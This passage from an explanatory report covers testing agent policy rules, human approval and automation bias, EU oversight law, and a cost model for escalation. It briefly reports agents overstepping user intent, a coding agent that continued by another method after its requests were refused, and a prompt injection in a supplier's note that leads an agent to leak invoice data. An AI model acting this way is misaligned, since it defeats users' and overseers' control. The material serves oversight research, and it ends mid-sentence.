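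In a separate test, Yu and colleagues switched off all these checks, and 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. The checks were still needed with a larger model, because its candidate rules had two of the same kinds of defect.

With the checks on, the final rules reduced the share of the airline agent's changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, and task success was no worse than with 16 hand-written rules. On retail tasks, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. About half of the remaining violations were of two requirements for which the system had produced no rule. Checking existing rules can't reveal a missing one, so someone also has to go through the policy and match each requirement to a rule.

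### Testing with example cases

Once a rule can function, the question is whether it gives the right verdicts. As *ToolGuardian* (2026) puts it, "determinism is not the same as correctness". The simplest test is a list of cases with the verdict that the policy's owner expects. For the airline's approval rule, it might begin like this:

| Earlier refunds on the booking | New refund | Supervisor's approval | Expected verdict |
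|---|---|---|---|
| None | €200.00 | None | Allow |
| None | €200.01 | None | Deny |
| €100 | €150 | None | Deny |
| None | €260 | For a total of €260 | Allow |
| €260 | €10 | For a total of €260 | Deny |
| Unknown | €50 | None | Deny |

The list needs refunds that should pass as well as refunds that shouldn't, because without the first and fourth cases, a rule that refused every refund would get a perfect score.

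A mutation test shows whether the list of cases is thorough enough. The tester deliberately introduces an error into the rule and checks whether any case fails. Changing `<=` to `<` makes the first case fail, but deleting the line that ties the approval to the booking changes none of the six verdicts. The list therefore needs a seventh case, in which the supervisor approved the same amount for a different booking.

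Example cases can't reveal a misunderstanding that the tester shares with the rule's author. This is a particular danger when one model writes both the rules and the tests, but people can share a mistake too. The airline policy in τ²-Bench forbids changing basic economy flights but lets passengers upgrade their cabin on the same flights. Yu and colleagues' system produced a rule that refused these upgrades. Their hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so all 228 refusals they checked against those rules appeared correct. They found the error only when they had another model review some of the refusals against the full policy and looked up the facts wherever it disagreed. *ToolGuardian* recommends having someone independent write some of the test scenarios.

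### Replaying past traffic

Replay applies new rules to recorded tool calls, which are more varied than the cases a tester would think of. Yu and colleagues used replay to find rules that block legitimate work. They replayed runs in which the agent had completed its task with no rules in force, assuming that most calls in those runs were proper.

The replay exposed a faulty rule for a telephone company. The policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the model had produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule had no structural defect, but it refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs (96%).

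Replay can miss less obvious errors. Yu and colleagues flagged a rule only if it refused at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs, and the mistake about cabin upgrades fell far below that threshold. Not every refusal is a false block, because a successful run can also contain an improper call that the benchmark's scoring ignores. The recordings contained no successful run for one of the airline tools, so the replay could not test its rule.

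*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* shows how badly a gap in the recordings can mislead. Its developers had a model translate the airline policy into rules five times. Each time, the model revised the rules until they agreed with an AI judge on every recorded decision. The developers then tested each set on three new tasks, with five attempts at each:

| Rules | Successful attempts (of 15) |
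|---|---|
| Hand-written | 15 |
| Translation 1 | 14 |
| Translation 2 | 15 |
| Translation 3 | 15 |
| Translation 4 | 13 |
| Translation 5 | 10 |

Seven of the eight failures were on one task, where the rules blocked a cancellation that the policy allows. The policy requires a particular kind of reason only when the customer relies on travel insurance, but the translated rules could require one for every cancellation. The recordings held three attempted cancellations, and the judge considered all three improper, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched the judge's decisions on all three.

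The judge used the same model as the translator, so it could have repeated the translator's misreadings. As a safeguard, the developers had a model that hadn't seen the policy describe each rule in plain English, and the system compared that description with the original requirement. Because this model didn't know what the policy required, it was less likely to read a requirement into a rule that didn't contain it.

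Replay also can't show what an agent would do after a refusal. The recording continues as if the call had succeeded, but a live agent might correct its mistake, give up or try another approach.

### Log-only running

Running the new rule in log-only mode tests it on current traffic, which can reveal problems that old recordings miss, such as a field renamed by a recent software update. Staff can also ask the people involved in a refund that the rule would have blocked, while they still remember it, whether it was legitimate.

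A trial can miss rare cases. If the rule wrongly refuses one refund request in 2,000, a trial of 2,000 requests has a 37% chance of including none of those cases (0.9995²⁰⁰⁰). The airline should therefore add rare but important cases, such as refunds after a flight turns back, to its list of examples. The trial may also miss attacks because they are rare.

Log-only running, like replay, can't show what happens after a refusal, because the agent never receives one. The new rule also doesn't protect the organisation during the trial. That may be acceptable for refunds, but not for actions such as deleting a live database. For such actions, the organisation can run the trial on a copy of the system, or let the rule block actions from the start and have staff review every refusal.

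### Proving something about every case

A proof covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of. For the approval rule, a solver can search for any combination of amount, booking and approval that lets a total above €200 pass without a supervisor. The airline can add any combination it finds to its example cases. If the solver proves that none exists, the rule always requires a supervisor for totals above €200.

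The airline should prove both that no large refund goes through unapproved and that every refund within the limit passes, because a rule set that refuses all refunds would satisfy the first property. It should repeat both proofs on the complete set of rules, because rules that work individually can fail when combined. Yu and colleagues found that two rules could each pass a deadlock check and still block each other, when each rule forbade the tool that would have satisfied the other.

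A proof about the rules does not cover the accuracy of the facts they receive. Suppose the agent sends two €150 refunds for the same booking at the same time, and the software calculates both totals before either payment appears in the records. Each total is €150, so both refunds pass and the customer gets €300 without approval, even though the rule worked as proved. To prevent this, the payment system has to process refunds on a booking one at a time.

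## Human review and how well reviewers perform

The airline's approval rule requires a supervisor to approve any refund above €200 before it is released. A program can check that the approval exists and matches the booking and the amount, but not whether the supervisor examined the case, so the rule protects the airline only if its supervisors review carefully.

### Approval, sampling and appeal

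With approval, a person decides before the action happens. The supervisor sees the proposed €260 refund, and it isn't paid until they agree. This can prevent a mistake, but the customer has to wait, and the supervisor has to judge each case as it arrives, often in a hurry.

With sampling, an auditor reads a random selection of refunds after the airline has paid them. This is too late to stop a wrong payment, but the auditor has more time and learns how common mistakes are. If 300 randomly chosen refunds contain no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because a 1% error rate would produce a sample with no mistakes only 5% of the time. Sampling will usually miss rare disasters. A mistake that occurs once in 10,000 refunds has only a 3% chance of appearing in a sample that size.

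An appeal starts when someone affected by a decision asks a person to reconsider it. The reviewer may then hear facts that aren't in any record. But appeals reveal only the mistakes that people notice and want to correct, and a customer who receives too much money won't appeal.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision. Like the deployer duties in Article 26, it won't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027.

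Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

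An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice limited a related argument in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that could argue it only calculated scores while lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is already an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A vendor whose software scores job applicants is probably in a similar position if recruiters reject nearly everyone with a low score. How closely reviewers follow the software's advice can therefore affect whether Article 22 applies.

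### The case for human judgement

Defenders of human review argue that some decisions need knowledge that no rule contains. For example, if a plane turns back, a supervisor can work out that the customer hasn't really travelled, even if nobody foresaw the situation, and can ask the customer about anything unclear.

Some policies also deliberately leave room for discretion. A lender may want its staff to consider an applicant who has little credit history but has just started a secure job. HIIG, a German research institute that studied lending, considers human judgement indispensable there, particularly in ambiguous cases.

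The accountability argument for human review doesn't depend on people making fewer mistakes than software. Someone who is refused a loan can explain their circumstances to a loan officer, who can change the decision and has to answer for it. A program can't consider a reason that its rules don't mention, and nobody can hold it responsible.

Some evidence suggests that people have context that software lacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces the user's approval in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change would know immediately that they hadn't agreed to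 let it overwrite the project's history.

Stronger evidence comes from *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a study of real recruiting for 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database, and recruiters could use or ignore the list before searching for themselves. Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

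In the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters used the list, the software's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 and the candidates recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.85. Because both figures come from the same vacancies, differences between jobs can't explain the improvement. When recruiters ignored the list, the candidates they contacted had a ratio of 0.81. The difference between 0.85 and 0.81 doesn't show that the list helped, because recruiters chose when to use it, partly based on how difficult the vacancy seemed.

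The study has other limits. The ratio doesn't account for qualifications, Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs, and Kaya works for the company. The software may also have learned its bias from recruiters' choices in earlier years, when they could see candidates' names and photographs, which Jobindex now hides. Jobindex's recruiters also do much more than approve a recommendation, since they search, compare candidates and decide whom to contact.

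### Approval fatigue

Reviewers whose only task is to approve or reject an action tend to approve almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most prompts concern safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

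To measure carelessness, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product. The testers' own files also weren't at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. But even if developers caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

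Reviewing code gives people more to examine than a permission prompt does. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people who had each reviewed such code at least ten times. They put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
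| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Yu, Jia and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, meaning that reviewers inspect less after many uneventful approvals. The 22% fall in comments fits this, but better code would also need fewer comments. The coding agents received updates during the study, and nobody measured the quality of their code.

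Other findings don't settle the question either. The proposed changes didn't become smaller, so reviewers weren't simply getting easier work. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, which suggests that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But this would also be expected if the agents were improving. The researchers found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and not with the date, but the two increase together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. Some reviewers (28%) approved less in the second half of their reviews than in the first.

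Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and 47.7% believed they read requests carefully. These answers are self-reported, and the Anthropic experiment suggests that some respondents overestimate how careful they are.

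However, 76.6% of respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues more closely checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Users who approve fewer steps may also have more attention for other kinds of oversight. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often.

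Many users eventually turn the prompts off, which can have serious results. Anthropic found that 62% of its users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. In the collection of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, Zhong and colleagues identified user review as a contributing factor in 105, including 80 in which the user had set the agent to run without approval. The collection contains only reported cases, so it can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

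### What the reviewer sees

In 31 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the request. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions, so even an attentive reviewer could approve it by mistake.

Sometimes the information a reviewer needs is missing from the request because it lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Text planted in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is harmless, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's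 instruction.

Hossain and colleagues built a prompt that states the consequence, in this case that the attachment contains material from the raw invoice rows and will go to the auditor. It also repeats the user's original instruction and links to the recorded events, but it leaves the reviewer to judge whether the action is allowed. They compared it with three other prompts in an experiment with 80 volunteers, who each decided on six safe and six unsafe requests:

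| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

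Giving reviewers the full log accounted for 22.5 points of the 30.8-percentage-point improvement between the first prompt and the last. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the reduction compared with the full-log prompt was 7.9 points after statistical adjustment, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two prompts.

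The better-informed reviewers also refused slightly more legitimate requests. This difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it would matter in practice because unsafe requests are much rarer than they were in the experiment. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe. At the measured rates, replacing the short description with the consequence prompt would lead reviewers to refuse about 31 more unsafe requests and about 580 more legitimate ones. Reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request may also become less alert than the volunteers, for whom half the requests were unsafe.

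The statements of consequence in the experiment were always correct, but in real use a program would have to produce them by tracking where data came from. Hossain and colleagues' tracking program detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. When it blocked actions without asking anyone, one agent caused a forbidden effect in 5.0% of runs, down from 43.3%. So if a program can establish that an action breaks a clear instruction, asking a person to approve it adds a chance of error. A person is more useful when the facts are known but it isn't clear whether the policy permits the action.

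### Wrong advice in medicine, hiring and lending

Developers approving commands may behave differently from doctors or loan officers, who have professional training and make decisions that directly affect other people. But experiments in medicine and lending have also found that reviewers often accept wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

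That average includes three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If both did equally well on those, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. Every physician in the trial had access to AI advice, so the result can't show whether those who received errors did worse than they would have done alone. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did measure how they performed without advice. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice made them much more likely to decide correctly than this baseline, and incorrect advice made them less accurate than it.

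Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. A real product would probably be wrong less often, but rarer errors might be even harder to notice.

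In a hiring study, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between equally qualified candidates of different races for 16 jobs. With no AI advice or neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates (University of Washington, 2025). When the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time (HR Dive). If a company had relied on these reviewers to correct a biased tool, they would have reproduced most of its bias.

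In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that was either fair or discriminatory. They were equally likely to follow either system. According to an early summary by Gaudeul and colleagues, they followed 55% of the advice. Frequent overrides therefore don't prove that oversight is effective, and an organisation that cites them as proof would also need to check whether they correct mistakes.

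These results seem to conflict with those from Jobindex, where recruiters made the software's selection more equal. Those recruiters couldn't see candidates' names or photographs, and they searched for candidates themselves instead of only responding to advice. Either difference could explain the better result, but no experiment has directly compared the two ways of working.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

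The most promising result in medicine comes from a second randomised trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 72 physicians trained in AI received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

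The rating was an average from three language models of different families, so the physicians may have done better because they received a second opinion, not because they paid closer attention. A second opinion is still useful, but it would fail if all the models made the same mistake. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light only together, so a hospital can't tell whether it needs both.

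A simpler remedy in hiring had a smaller effect. HR Dive reports that bias fell by only 13% among participants in the Wilson study who first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious preferences.

Explaining an AI's recommendations is a less reliable remedy for automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that giving clinicians these explanations doesn't consistently reduce the bias and can increase their trust in wrong recommendations.

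One attempt to reduce fatigue by showing people fewer prompts made protection worse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group allowed or denied every action themselves. In the second group, a model decided which actions needed approval. The third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

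| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model, which referred some actions to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The user's standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

Users chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 standing rules, which left most decisions for later. When a prompt appeared for an unrequested action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action. Perhaps they felt that setting the rules had already protected them, but the experiment didn't test why.

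The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group with standing rules. Participants may also have welcomed some of the unrequested actions, since even in the group that decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. Still, the result suggests that an organisation shouldn't assume fewer prompts will produce more careful decisions.

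Another way to reduce prompts is to let the agent work on staged files and have the user review all the changes before they take effect. Zhong and colleagues tested their staging filesystem on 112 routine tasks. Agents completed 99% of them, the same rate as without staging, and interrupted the user less often. Staging saves time, as reviewing afterwards does, but still lets the user prevent damage. The test doesn't show whether a user would notice one harmful change in a long list, and staging can't help with actions that take effect outside the files, such as payments.

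### Remedies that remain proposals

Yu, Jia and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so nobody reviews too much of an agent's work, sending long runs of approvals by one person for a second inspection, and showing reviewers changes in their approval rate alongside defects found later. They didn't test any of these measures. Rotation, for example, might keep people alert, but it could also remove the reviewers who know a system best.

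Salerno and colleagues propose that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone, and that users be able to refuse a whole approach as well as a single action. One interviewee had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals. The researchers also warn against software that learns from past approvals what to approve in future, because a user who clicked through a hundred prompts may have been tired or in a hurry.

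Other proposals concern the reviewer's task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out a framework in which an organisation first writes down what a system is for, what could go wrong and how it will measure the outcome. Its hiring example is software that scores video interviews from 0 to 100, and the main risk is discrimination against individuals or groups. Writing down these risks would make clear that reviewing interviews one at a time doesn't cover the risk to groups.

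None of these studies measured how well people reconsider decisions on appeal. An applicant's objection helps the reviewer by pointing to a possible mistake. But if the reviewer can see the original score, they may rely on it as heavily as the first reviewer did. An organisation could test for this by having a second person decide some appeals without seeing the score, then comparing the results.

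An organisation can also test its own reviewers with the method Anthropic used, by occasionally inserting a request that should fail and counting how many reviewers reject it. The software must ensure that approving the test request has no effect. The organisation should also insert sound requests that look unusual, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

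## Dividing cases between rules, classifiers and people

An airline that handles 20,000 refund requests a month can't have a supervisor study each one, and a supervisor who tried would soon approve them without reading them. Most requests don't need a supervisor. The airline can use rules to refuse a refund for a flown flight or pay €80 to a verified customer, and leave the supervisor the cases where judgement could change the answer.

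### The usual order

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls the common arrangement an "approval gate". The program blocks whatever a deny rule forbids, then allows whatever an allow rule clears, and sends the rest to a person. The paper sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do.

Some systems send cases to a classifier before involving a person. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, rules allow actions such as reading files and editing files inside the project. A classifier assesses most of the rest, including shell commands and web requests. The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about only the actions that the first flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another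 approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

Products differ in when they check whether an action needs approval. Claude Code applies its permission rules in the order deny, ask, allow, and the first match decides, according to Anthropic's documentation. Docker's agent software uses the order deny, allow, ask. Suppose an airline allows refunds up to €200 but requires approval for any refund to a bank account the customer added that day. A €150 refund to a new account matches both rules. It would go to a supervisor under Claude Code's order but would be paid without approval under Docker's. An airline that moved its rules from Claude Code to Docker's software could therefore lose this approval step without any error message.

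Allow rules need care because an action they clear may get no further check. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Some rules cleared every command in a language such as Python, and so permitted almost any action. Auto mode ignores these rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

### How the three compare

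| | Rule | Classifier | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same verdict for the same facts | Can vary between runs and wordings | Varies between reviewers and with fatigue |
| Speed | Usually under a millisecond | Milliseconds to seconds | Seconds to days, including the queue |
| Cost per case | Almost nothing once someone has written it | Small | Wages and the cost of waiting |
| New situations | Applies the default, or a rule that doesn't fit | Gives a verdict, with errors that are hard to predict | Can ask questions and look for facts |
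| Explanation | Names the rule and the facts | Gives a score, or reasoning that may be wrong | Can give reasons and discuss them |
| Accountability | The rule's owner | Whoever chose the model and the threshold | The reviewer, given enough time and authority |

Consistent enforcement is useful only if the rule is right. The baggage check that Reddy and colleagues tested was perfectly consistent, but 40 of its 42 blocks were wrong.

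The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends fixed rules for higher-risk actions and models for risks that are hard to define, such as harmful content. It describes how the drug company MSD is adding a layer of runtime policy enforcement before it lets agents work at the highest levels of autonomy.

Organisations can have a classifier escalate its low-confidence cases to a person. Yan tested this with a language model that sorted agents' tools into categories such as spending and deleting. When Yan simulated rules that each forbade one category, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Most of the misses remained because the model had assigned those wrong labels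 with high confidence. Organisations should therefore also escalate high-stakes cases, however confident the classifier is.

Whether a person does better than a classifier depends on how the person works. Anthropic examined coding sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions, so differences between users or tasks may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice is reasonable if developers read more carefully when checking one important change than when clicking through 50 prompts.

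The organisation remains responsible whichever method it uses. It can hold a reviewer to account for a careless approval, but this is unfair if the reviewer had only a few seconds per case or no real power to refuse.

### Designing an escalation

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Its example of an unusual action is an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Including unusual actions helps with situations that nobody wrote a rule for, because a program can detect that a route is odd without identifying the reason.

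Approvals can last for different periods. In Tencent's coding agent, which IMDA describes, reading a file needs no approval, approval to edit files lasts for one session, and approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the software can require approval again.

IMDA also advises short, clear requests instead of long logs, but shortness alone isn't enough. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw only a short description of the action scored 57.1% on comprehension, compared with 76.7% for those who saw the full log and 81.7% for those who also saw the consequence stated. The extra understanding took effort, with ratings on a standard workload scale rising from 27.3 with the short description to 43.0 with the stated consequence. Better requests take more of a reviewer's attention, which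 is a reason to send fewer of them.

The request should also distinguish a likely breach from missing evidence. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete, and "violation" only when they show a breach. In their tests, the software blocked both. An organisation could instead block violations and escalate unknown cases, telling the reviewer which fact is missing.

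Each type of action needs its own fallback for when no human approver is available. IMDA recommends denying the action, which suits payments and deletions. In Huang and Zhou's design for a hospital emergency department, a nurse and an AI system have 60 seconds to judge how urgent a patient is. Refusing to act isn't an option there, and underestimating the urgency could be fatal, so the system leans towards treating the patient as more urgent.

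Choosing the right cases to escalate doesn't ensure that people decide them well. In Yan's experiment, a model chose which actions to refer to users. It referred all seven that went beyond the request, but participants still approved 46.1% of them. Having the model choose removed almost half the prompts, but average total time fell only from 142 to 120 seconds, perhaps because the model had removed the easiest decisions.

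IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, to check whether they are paying attention. A low override rate can also mean that the requests were good, so the organisation still needs to plant test requests.

### Delay as a risk and as a safeguard

Hutchinson, a product manager at the governance software company OneTrust, argues that waiting for people to act is a risk and calls the delay a "latency tax". If a credit model starts to perform worse for one group of borrowers, the harm continues while someone notices, files a form and waits for a review. A program could alert the model's owner immediately. Hutchinson wants people to keep handling unusual cases and judgement calls, and wants to remove only the delay between a problem and the response.

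OneTrust sells a policy engine, and the article ends by promoting it. The article's evidence is also thin. It cites a McKinsey survey in which organisations with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to see revenue growth from AI, but successful companies may be able to afford more monitoring, and revenue growth doesn't measure harm from delay. Hutchinson also says the EU AI Act already requires continuous monitoring of high-risk systems, but the Act's rules for those systems did not yet apply when the article appeared in May 2026.

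The argument is nevertheless sound where harm continues during the wait, as with a data leak or a faulty credit model, but much weaker where waiting delays the harm. Delaying a rejection letter by three days does little damage compared with a wrong rejection, and in that time the applicant can correct an error, the employer can obtain a missing document, and a second person can read the file.

Delay matters most where a decision affects someone's rights. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warns that proposed changes to the GDPR could make automated decisions the default in employment and credit and turn human intervention into a formality. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objects that the European Commission wants to move away from the GDPR's general ban on solely automated decisions. Both are advocacy groups, and governments were still negotiating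 the proposal in May, as the Council of the EU's compromise text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), shows. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July.

A delay protects people only if someone uses the time to review the case. An applicant gains nothing from a week in a queue if the reviewer then signs off in 16 seconds, and a borrower can lose the house they hoped to buy while waiting for a decision. Much of the conflict between speed and careful review disappears if software acts immediately to stop possible harm and people make the final decision. For example, a program can suspend a faulty credit model within seconds while loan officers decide the waiting applications.

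### A cost model

For each proposed action, an organisation can allow it, block it or have a person review it. A simple model compares the expected cost of the three choices. It uses six quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the action breaches the policy.
- *L* is the loss if a breach goes ahead.
- *B* is the cost of blocking a legitimate action.
- *c* is the cost of one review, including the reviewer's time and the wait.
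- *m* is the reviewer's miss rate, the share of breaches that the reviewer approves.
- *r* is the false-rejection rate, the share of legitimate actions that the reviewer refuses.

The expected costs are then:

Allow = pL

Block = (1 − p)B

Review = c + p × m × L + (1 − p) × r × B

Allowing an action costs money only if it is a breach, and blocking it costs money only if it is legitimate. Reviewing it always costs *c*, plus the cost of any breaches the reviewer allows and any legitimate actions the reviewer blocks.

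Suppose one action in 100 is a breach, and that a breach costs €10,000, a wrongful block €50 and a review €3. These costs are invented. The miss and false-rejection rates are those Hossain and colleagues measured in their experiment, for reviewers who saw a short description of the action and for reviewers who saw its consequence stated.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.01 × 10,000 | €100.00 |
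| Block | 0.99 × 50 | €49.50 |
| Review with a short description (m = 0.55, r = 0.083) | 3 + 55.00 + 4.11 | €62.11 |
| Review with the consequence stated (m = 0.242, r = 0.142) | 3 + 24.20 + 7.03 | €34.23 |

The best choice depends on the quality of the review. If reviewers are given the short description, the organisation would do better to block every such action than to ask anyone. Review is the cheapest option when reviewers are told the consequence. Reviewers who were told it took about twice as long over each decision, but even if that doubled the cost of a review to €6, the total would be only about €37.

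Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the miss rate may be higher when only one in 100 is unsafe. If the false-rejection rate stayed at 14.2%, review would be cheaper than blocking as long as the miss rate was below about 39%.

The model also explains the usual order. With the same costs, the cheapest choice depends on how likely a breach is:

| What the reviewer sees | Allow if p is | Review if p is | Block if p is |
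|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | Below 0.16% | 0.16% to 0.77% | Above 0.77% |
| The consequence | Below 0.13% | 0.13% to 1.6% | Above 1.6% |

Rules can settle actions that are almost certainly legitimate or almost certainly breaches, and human review is worth its cost for the cases in between. A classifier helps by estimating where each case falls. The range in which review is worthwhile can be narrow. If a classifier puts the chance that an action is a €10,000 breach at 10%, blocking the action costs €45 on average. Sending it to even the better reviewers would cost about €251, because they would still approve roughly a quarter of the breaches.

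The same formula applies to a classifier that makes the decision itself. Anthropic's two-stage classifier missed 17% of the actions in which an agent had overstepped and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. In this example, its mistakes would cost about €17 per action. The first stage alone missed 6.6% and blocked 8.5%, which would cost about €11. The stricter filter is cheaper here because a wrongful block costs far less than a breach. If only one action in 10,000 were a breach, however, the full classifier would be cheaper, at about €0.37 per action compared with €4.30 for the first stage alone.

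These figures don't show that the classifier is better than the reviewers in the experiment, because the two were tested on different tasks. The classifier's miss rate comes from only 52 actions, and some of those were collected because an employee had refused them, so people had already caught part of what the classifier missed.

### When reviewers have too much to review

So far the model treats the miss rate as fixed, but reviewers may miss more as requests pile up. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with a program that either allows a coding agent's action or escalates it to a person. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of escalations, *n*, exceeds a capacity, *C*. After that, the share caught falls by two percentage points per review, down to a minimum of 20%:

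Share caught = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions up to the 25th request, half at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions and varied how many the program escalated:

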